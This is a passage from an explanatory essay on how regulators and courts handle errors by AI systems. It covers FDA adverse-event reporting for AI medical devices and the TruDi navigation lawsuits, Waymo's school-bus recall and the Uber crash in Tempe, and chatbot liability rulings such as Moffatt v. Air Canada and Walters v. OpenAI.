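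Collecting 200 cancer cases can take a long time. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, a hospital must screen 10,000 people to find 50 cases and 40,000 to find 200. By the 200th case, a program at the reduced rate would have missed about 20 more cancers than it should have. Four hospitals could reach 200 cases in a quarter of the time by pooling their results. If each hospital instead ran its own check on 50 cases, the chance that at least one would report a problem would be about 96 percent if the program's detection rate had fallen and about 9 percent if it had not.

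These figures are somewhat optimistic. They assume that the hospital knows about every cancer, but a tumour that both the program and the radiologist missed may not be found until a year or two later. Misses may also cluster in one kind of patient, as in the pneumonia example. The size of the drop would then depend on how many such patients a hospital has, and a hospital with few might see no drop.

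The 5 percent limit is a convention among statisticians, and the FDA's rule does not mention it. A maker must report when information "reasonably suggests" a reportable event, which could well be a lower standard. A program at the reduced rate is about nine times as likely as one at the promised rate to miss ten of 50 cancers, and nearly twice as likely to miss eight. A cautious maker might investigate after eight misses and accept more false alarms.

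Such a malfunction may therefore be visible only across many cases, while the reporting system mainly collects single events. Among 100 cancers, the slipped program would miss about 20, which is 10 more than its labelling allows. Nothing in the individual reports would distinguish the extra misses from the expected ones. The FDA also could not find the detection rate from the number of reports without knowing how many cancers the program had been shown. Twenty reported misses could come from 200 cancers at the promised rate or 100 at the reduced rate.

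The harmless misses are also the least likely to reach the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. A radiologist who corrects the program twice a week has enough evidence to estimate its error rate but no legal duty to report it. The same gap in reporting would hide a runway camera's errors if pilots always noticed them.

The rules allow some use of aggregate evidence. A maker's 5-day deadline can start when a responsible employee learns "from any information, including any trend analysis" that a reportable problem needs urgent action. Makers can also list a review of historical data as part of an investigation. In an IMDRF example about a dialysis alarm, the maker looked for a rising trend in complaints and found none. But the number of complaints may not track how often a device fails, because it also depends on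 how many hospitals have bought the device and whether users have stopped complaining.

Makers of certain devices can report malfunctions in a quarterly summary, under a programme that the FDA first piloted in 2015 (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA aims to clarify device malfunction summary reporting requirements*). The programme is voluntary and excludes deaths and serious injuries (PolicyRisk, *FDA Keeps the Paper Trail on Devices That Fail*). It reduces paperwork but doesn't settle whether a missed diagnosis is a malfunction, because a maker must decide that about individual missed diagnoses before summarising them.

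### What the FDA's database could show

For decades, device reports went into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made what they describe as the first systematic assessment of how the FDA tracks AI devices after they go on sale. They examined the adverse event reports for about 950 devices approved from 2010 through 2023 and concluded that the existing system was inadequate for judging whether the devices were safe and effective.

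The reports come from very few products. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* describes a separate review that linked 489 adverse events to 36 devices, or 5.2 percent of those it covered. That implies about 650 other devices had no reports. Perhaps most of them worked well, but a program that missed one cancer in five could also have no reports if nobody noticed the misses, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

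Of the 489 events, 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death, so makers and users did report many events in which nobody was badly hurt. The same review found that nearly three-quarters of the FDA's public summaries for these devices gave no statistical or clinical performance data, such as the share of diseased patients the device detects. For those devices, an outsider who collected 200 confirmed cancers and counted how many the device missed might have no published rate to compare the result with. The maker may have an unpublished rate, but then only the maker can tell whether the device still matches it.

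Even when a report exists, it may not show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. The researchers judged 108 (25 percent) potentially related to the AI, while another 148 (about 35 percent) contained too little information to tell. The true share could be anywhere from 25 to 60 percent, a range too wide to tell us much about whether the algorithms are getting better or worse.

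Some wrong outputs result from problems that occur before the algorithm runs. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises a study of 266 safety events from six years of MAUDE reports. About 82 percent involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11 percent involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. Patients were harmed in 16 percent of the events, and problems with how people used the devices were more common in the harmful events than in the others.

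These findings could support calling many of the events user error, but they also support the FDA's reason for wanting such errors reported. If a technician submits a blurred scan and the program labels it "normal", the technician has made an error, but a better-designed program might have rejected the scan. Retraining that technician would not stop the program from accepting blurred scans from other technicians.

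The number of failures counted for Medtronic's heart monitors can vary greatly with how each incident is classified. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) found at least 16 reports claiming that the company's AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. After reviewing all 16, it told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that some of the others involved how the data were displayed, though it declined to explain each incident fully.

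Medtronic may be right, since a doctor who cannot find a recorded event on a screen might assume the monitor never detected it. But a display that confuses doctors is also part of the device. The company acknowledges in its literature that its AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms, so even the one miss Medtronic accepted might fall within the specification. Depending on how a malfunction is defined, the 16 reports could contain 16 malfunctions, one or none.

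A recall corrects a fault in a product rather than recording what happened to one patient. In a letter published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Reuters reports that 43 percent of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls may mean that testing before sale was too light, and they may also partly reflect how easily makers can find and correct software faults. The review in Radiology Business counted only 40 recalls, presumably because it covered different devices or counted recalls differently, so neither total is a good measure of how often AI devices fail.

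### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. According to an Acclarent post, the software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the physician chooses.

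In the about three years that TruDi was on the market before AI was added, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that from the addition of AI to late 2025, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. In most of the injury reports, the system had allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

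Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), a roughly ninefold increase. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI made operations more dangerous. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed, and nobody can work out that rate without knowing how many operations used the system before and after the change. Publicity and recalls can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event.

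The two stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon during an operation in June 2022. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery. Donna Fernihough, whose carotid artery allegedly burst during an operation by the same surgeon in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system "inconsistent, inaccurate, and unreliable". According to one of the suits, the product was arguably safer before the company added AI.

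Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. It said the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong.

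Integra's reply is partly right. Under the FDA's rules, filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device contributed to the event, and the agency warns that reports alone cannot establish blame. This protection makes sense because manufacturers would report less if every report could be used as an admission of fault. But Integra understates the allegations in many of the reports. A report that a navigation system showed an instrument in the wrong place is an allegation of a specific error, even if unconfirmed, and not just a record that the system was switched on.

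A recall provides firmer evidence that the display could be wrong. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that in September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with one version of the software until they had installed an update. The screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong position, which could lead to a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The recall covered 141 units, and the FDA listed the cause as "software design change".

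Under the American definition, a wrong tip position on a surgical navigation screen is a malfunction whether or not anything in the unit has broken. The FDA traced this error to a design change, so every affected customer needed new software. The recall does not settle either lawsuit, because it concerns curettes and the lawsuits describe operations to widen the sinuses with a balloon. The recall record also does not mention AI. Planning a path and tracking an instrument are different tasks, so ordinary software could cause the display error even in a product sold for its AI.

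Whether the strokes resulted from a malfunction or a surgeon's mistake depends largely on what the screen showed. If it showed the instrument at a safe distance from the artery when the instrument was actually too close, the surgeon might have acted reasonably on false information, as the Patriot crew probably did when it fired at the Tornado. If the displayed position was correct, the surgeon's judgment would be in question. The system's logs and the surgical records would be better evidence than the FDA reports, but a court order has kept some of the material confidential. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both cases were still in progress when it published its report.

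Fernihough's suit claims that Acclarent set "as a goal only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology, and that it went ahead despite a warning from the surgeon, who was then its paid consultant. Reuters could not establish whether he gave that warning. If the specification did include that goal, it would not necessarily excuse errors in one case out of five, because the labelling also counts, and surgeons would probably not expect a navigation system to be wrong that often. In court, a low target could hurt the company more than a malfunction would, because it would suggest that the company chose to accept the errors.

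### Reporting changes in 2026

On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It scheduled the replacement of MAUDE, the device database, for May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a trade guide published in early June, says the replacement has taken place. *Adverse Events Centralized* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), a law firm's note for companies, says that AEMS offers near real-time data and better analysis, and that some country and event codes will no longer be valid.

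Faster publication and one search page should help people notice clusters of similar reports. But a merged database still contains only the reports that someone chose or was required to file. The FDA's coding instructions, updated in April, also still require makers to code each event separately. Makers must supply at least one code of each of seven types, which cover the device problem, the component involved, the investigation, its findings and conclusion, and the effects on the patient, but not the number of patients whose scans the device read correctly.

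Hospitals and industry disagree about whether the FDA's monitoring of AI devices needs to change. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that industry groups think the agency's existing tools are adequate, with stricter controls for riskier devices. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to update adverse event reporting to account for the particular features of AI. The industry groups are reasonably concerned about burdening low-risk products. But for a device sold on a stated error rate, the hospitals have the stronger case, because even diligent reporting of single events cannot show whether that rate still holds.

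Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed two remedies for AI devices whose unpredictable outputs could seriously harm patients. One is to retest them periodically on existing test data, and the other is to monitor their performance through registries that combine results from many health systems. Retesting is cheap and could catch a bad update, like version 2.3 of the pneumonia program, if the test images included enough elderly patients with lung disease. It would not catch a decline caused by a new scanner or a change in the patients, because the test images would stay the same. A registry could catch such a decline, and it could collect 200 cancer cases much sooner than one hospital, but somebody would have to check the final diagnoses of patients the program classified as healthy.

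The FDA has also lost some of the people who might do this work. Its main unit for AI in medical imaging had grown to about 40 scientists by early 2025. Former employees told Reuters the unit's scientists checked whether a device's performance deteriorated over time. About 15 of them then left or lost their jobs in government staff cuts. A spokesperson for the health department said the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices and continues to recruit.

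A specification is harder to write for generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's view that the possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous for the usual method of testing a representative sample. The discussion paper considers assessing these devices partly as clinicians are assessed. This would move them closer to the standards people apply to mistakes, as malpractice insurance for an AI prescriber already does. The paper also describes ways to monitor devices after sale in proportion to their risk (FDA, 2026).

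The comment period closed on 19 October. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device. In March 2026 the agency did give "breakthrough" status to an application that deals directly with patients, but that status does not authorise its sale. If the FDA authorises such a product under the current rules, its maker will have to report malfunctions like any other device company. The maker will first need a written account of what counts as a correct answer and how many wrong answers are acceptable.

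## Robotaxis: driving errors handled as vehicle defects

The maker of a driverless car has less freedom than the maker of a scan-reading program to choose what success rate to promise, because traffic law already defines correct behavior in many situations. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals go off or the bus moves on. A driverless taxi that passes such a bus has produced a wrong output, whatever error rate its maker promised. People can still disagree about whether the taxi is more like a driver who broke the law or a car with bad brakes. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was treated both ways in 2025 and 2026.

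### The Austin school buses

On 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's school buses 19 times since the school year began in August. The district's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes one car that drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

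The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports described a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the problem as "traffic safety violations". In the United States, the states license drivers and punish them for such violations, while the federal government regulates vehicles. NHTSA could order a remedy only if it found a defect, so the limits of its powers strongly influenced its decision to treat the driving errors as a possible defect.

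In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA treats Waymo's driving errors partly as a driver's mistakes and partly as malfunctions. It asks whether Waymo believes its approach to stopped school buses complies with traffic law, and why, much as a court might ask a driver. It also asks for the "failure mode", whether the car was running in a degraded state, and what warning anyone would have that the system was malfunctioning. Another question asks how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into an error rate.

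On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road. The filing says the system "reasoned that it should proceed", wording more often used of people.

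Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses and decided to issue a recall. By then the cars needed no further repair, and because Waymo owned them all, it had no customers to notify. The recall mainly put on public record a cause, a list of affected software and a date by which Waymo said it had solved the problem.

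A human driver who passed one of these buses would have received a $300 citation. Waymo received citations too, because under a city ordinance the district mails them to the vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. All 19 violations would cost $5,700, which is not much of a deterrent to a company of Waymo's size. Other traffic offences are harder to enforce. An official of the Austin Municipal Court told Axios, in *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026), that the court has to work out which corporate representative to summon and has few ways to make a company comply with its orders. Waymo says it pays valid tickets.

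### After the software update

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the last violation was on 14 November.

Later violations are better evidence. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 by mid-January, five more than two months earlier. Allowing for holidays, that is a little under one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. The update may have helped, though with numbers this small the drop could be chance. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the behaviour it recalled, while the district had counted 19 violations over much the same period. Some of the others may have had a different cause, which the update would not have removed.

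One of the January violations had a different immediate cause, a person's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights strobing and its stop arms out. The software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

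*NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published within two days by the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, announced a conclusion that the NTSB had not reached. The remote assistant in Michigan gave a wrong answer, but whether the error was unreasonable depends on what the assistant's screen showed, which the NTSB's preliminary account leaves out. Somebody also designed the system so that one wrong answer from the assistant was enough to move a car that had correctly stopped. Remote staff may well affect many other decisions, but outsiders cannot tell how many. All seven companies questioned by Senator Markey’s office, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often these staff intervene.

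On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether a recall's remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. If its total includes the 19 early cases in Austin, at least 20 must have come later, many more than the district had reported by January.

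That shows that the update left a good part of the problem unsolved. The update may still have helped, because the period after it was several times as long as the period before. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations could reflect a later and better repair, but schools close for the summer and a citation requires a camera or a police officer. The NTSB added an incident of 25 March to its investigation and had not published a probable cause by late 2026.

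### Three engineering standards for a misread signal

Suppose a driverless car detects a stopped school bus but mistakes its flashing red lights for ordinary tail lights and drives past. Car engineers had already divided this kind of problem by cause, and three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different possible causes.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system fails or behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Water in a camera's connector might interrupt the video so that a flashing light looks steady. A programming error might delete the word "flashing" before it reaches the software that plans the car's route. Engineers following the standard would look for ways to detect such faults and keep the car safe, perhaps with a second camera or a rule that the car remains stopped if the camera signal drops out.

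ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken. The insufficiency can be in the system's capabilities or in its specification. For example, a working camera may be unable to make out red lights against a low sun, or the specification may require the car to stop for school buses and to keep out of their way without defining which rule takes priority. Engineers following the standard search for the conditions that trigger such errors, including conditions nobody has thought of yet, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

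ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) explains how to apply both approaches to components that use AI. A vision model trained on pictures of buses with older bulbs, for example, might do badly on the LED strobes of newer buses. The document covers whether the training data included the situations the car will meet, how developers tested the model on data not used in training, and how they will monitor it on the road. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

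The error in Waymo's recall looks like a case for ISO 21448. The sensors worked, the car recognised the bus and stopped, and then one reasonable rule overrode a more important one. But the behaviour appeared only after a software release, and Waymo surely never intended its cars to drive past stop arms. An engineer could therefore call it malfunctioning behaviour under ISO 26262, caused by an error in the update. The word "intended" makes the error hard to classify, as it did with the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Developers can avoid most of this problem by applying both standards to the same car, since neither requires them to decide in advance which kind of error they will find. A court or an insurer that looked only for malfunctioning behaviour would still have to decide what was intended.

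### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a developmental automated driving system was controlling the car, with a safety driver on board. The driver's job was to watch the road and take over if the software went wrong.

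The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 miles per hour, a car travels over 100 metres in that time, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in less than 30. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched between the two several times. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as an unknown object at 1.5 seconds, and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

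Each time the classification changed, Uber's software also discarded the object's recent movements, which it could have used to predict where the object would go. It treated an "unknown" object as standing still because that class had no goal, and it assumed a "bicycle" would probably travel along its lane. So the system kept tracking an object that was moving steadily into the car's path without predicting that it would get there.

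The software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second then, while the system checked the hazard or the driver took over, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The software began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking system whenever its software was driving.

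Each of these steps followed the design, so the software did not malfunction as ISO 26262 defines the term. It had several functional insufficiencies, and Uber relied on the safety driver to compensate for them, but she was looking at her phone. In November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of these to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

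Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between Uber and its driver than the NTSB did. In March 2019, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Prosecuting the safety driver was defensible, since she had one main task and neglected it. But her inattention was a predictable hazard, as the Patriot crews' trust in automation had already shown, and Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. The software's error in Tempe was at least as bad as Waymo's in Austin and much more harmful, but no one held it to the standards for drivers, because the person in the front seat could be treated as the driver. In Austin no one was in that seat, so any legal action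 had to concern the owner or the product.

### Laws that treat the software as a driver

Some lawmakers have tried to hold manufacturers responsible for traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but let it go because state law required them to issue such tickets to a driver. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The notice itself carries no fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

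This is closer to points on a driving licence than to a fine. An officer has to show only that the car broke a traffic rule, not that any part of it was defective, and the department can act on a pattern of such notices. A permit covers a whole fleet, so the threat to it matters far more to a company than a $300 fine would. Much depends on whether the department will use that power against a company whose cars seldom hurt anyone.

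The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and the regulator can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation.

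The Act also protects a person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, provided they take over when properly prompted. This would not have helped the safety driver in Tempe, because her car was a prototype that no regulator would have authorised. But under the Act, sitting in the driver's seat does not by itself make a person responsible for the software's driving. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

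"Careful and competent" is a description of how a person drives, but the Act uses it mainly to decide which vehicles may go on the road. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would apply a similar comparison to each crash. They propose that the law should recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver ran a red light and hit someone, a court would ask whether a reasonable human driver would have done so. If not, the computer driver was negligent and the manufacturer would pay. (The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed a "reasonable computer" test for accidents in general.)

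Treating the error as negligent driving would make an injured person's claim much easier to prove. She could use the same evidence as in any other crash, such as a video of the red light, whereas proving a design defect would probably require experts to examine the manufacturer's software and show that a better design was available. She would also not have to show whether a malfunction or a functional insufficiency caused the error. The manufacturer would still have to pay for a negligent crash even if its cars crash less often than people do, just as a surgeon with an excellent record has to pay for a careless operation. If the cars are safer, the manufacturer will face fewer claims.

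The comparison with a human driver is less helpful when the software's abilities differ greatly from a person's. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. According to NHTSA, the child reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. This is a good defence if one considers only what the car did after the child appeared. But a careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA was looking for a vehicle defect, but it set out to investigate whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, which is very close to Widen and Koopman's question.

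### What other manufacturers can learn

Austin's school police complained that people who receive a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that about 98 percent of ticketed drivers in the district received no second ticket. That is weaker evidence that tickets change behavior than it sounds, because most drivers never get such a ticket, and many of the 98 percent would probably have avoided a second one anyway. The complaint still identifies a real difference, because a fined driver can decide to be more careful the next morning, while a fined company has to find the cause, change the software and test the change.

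The best argument for treating the error as a defect is that other companies can learn from the recall report. Waymo's report shows that a feature for getting out of the way of buses can override the rule to stop for them, and that a change in how software predicts other vehicles' behaviour can trigger this. Any company with a similar feature could test for the same conflict within days. Other companies learn almost nothing from a ticket, which gives a place, a time and an offence, and goes to the owner of one car. Even a correct finding that a Waymo car had driven carelessly would not have shown them what to test.

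But a recall report contains only what its author has understood and chosen to disclose. The public learned from the district's cameras and citations, not from the recall, that the cars were still passing buses after the update. Tickets can reveal that an error has come back even when its cause is new, such as a remote assistant's wrong answer. Regulators therefore need both recall reports and tickets, and it would help if someone collected traffic violations by software version instead of leaving them in city court files.

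Koopman complained in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo had twice promised a fix that did not end the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he urged other companies to ask how they would know of such violations before social media shamed them. Waymo's own monitoring partly answers that question, since it picked up an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first of its kind. But Waymo did not decide on a software change until 30 October, nearly two weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation.

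### Whether one error should condemn a fleet

A person who illegally passes one school bus does not normally lose their licence, and Waymo's defenders can argue that a fleet that drives as well as people do should get the same tolerance. Americans illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026). Austin's school district recorded more than 7,000 violations in the same period that it counted 24 by Waymo. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Waymo also says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a figure it repeated when it announced the recall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

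None of these figures measures how often Waymo's cars make errors when they meet a stopped school bus. Waymo's 24 violations are about a third of 1 percent of Austin's total, but its cars may also have been a very small share of the traffic that met a stopped bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, after the November update, the company said it believed its cars handled these encounters better than human drivers. NHTSA requested the number of encounters, which would make it possible to check that claim. A low overall crash rate is not enough to check it, because it can hide a specific weakness around buses, like the X-ray program's weakness at the top of the lung.

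Suppose robotaxis and human drivers illegally pass stopped buses at the same rate. A driver who does so in one encounter out of 1,000, and meets one stopped bus a week, will do it about once in 19 years. A fleet of 3,067 cars with the same error rate and exposure will do it about three times a week. So will 3,067 human drivers, which means the size of the fleet doesn't make its cars more dangerous than people. But the fleet is easier to correct, because a single update can reach every car, while improving the human drivers would mean changing the habits of thousands of people who passed the bus for different reasons. A recall is therefore worthwhile even if the software is no worse than a person.

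A recall also doesn't have to take the fleet off the road, and Waymo's cars stayed in service throughout. The district's demand to keep them off the road at school times was much stricter. Meeting it would have cost Waymo fares and left some passengers without a ride, but it would also have prevented most of the later violations, whatever their cause. Because nobody could yet say why the cars kept passing buses, such a temporary limit looks like the more sensible precaution.

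Any repair can introduce a new error. The rule that sent cars past school buses was meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles. In March 2026, a self-driving car got in the way of an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin. If engineers make the cars less likely to move when they detect flashing red lights, they will have to test the change around ambulances as well as school buses.

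## Chatbots and an AI prescriber judged by a standard of care

A court judging a robotaxi as a driver can look to traffic law for what a careful driver does. Chatbots have no comparable set of rules, and people can ask them about almost anything. Courts have had to work out how much care a company owes to the people who read a chatbot's answers and the people named in them.

### A refund policy and an invented accusation

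On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

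British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone to whom one owes a duty of care. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

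Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he had almost no evidence to go on. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, points out that it may not have used AI at all. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers found a lack of care largely because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

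That reasoning works well for a fixed web page, which an employee can proofread, but less well for a language model that composes a new answer each time. An airline that had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions and found one error in 1,000 might have a defence, but Rivers did not have to consider how many wrong answers a careful company's chatbot may give.

A court in Georgia did have to consider it. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money, according to the ABA Journal. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, which Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations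 and defamation liability*.

One reason for the ruling was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Cason's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Another reason was that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must prove in the United States. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the company worked to reduce such errors and cautioned users about them, according to Big Law Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT’s alleged false output*. Finally, Walters had no damages to claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that he admitted the output had not harmed him.

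Walters had also argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason rejected this because it would impose strict liability, making a developer liable for errors no matter how careful it had been. She accepted that some errors would remain and looked at what OpenAI had done about them. The ruling may not protect OpenAI in a harder case. The journalist had access to the real complaint and soon found that the summary was false, but an employer who read the same accusation while checking a job applicant might have believed it.

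### Google's search summaries

In 2026, a Munich court dealt with a false accusation in Google's AI Overviews without asking whether Google had been careful. Two publishers had complained about these summaries, which appear above Google's search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. The AI had mixed the publishers up with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

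The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May but became widely known in June. It is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Under the German rule the court applied, a person who infringes someone's rights can be ordered to stop even if they were not at fault, so reasonable care was no defence. A claim for damages could have raised the question of reasonable care, but the publishers asked only for an injunction.

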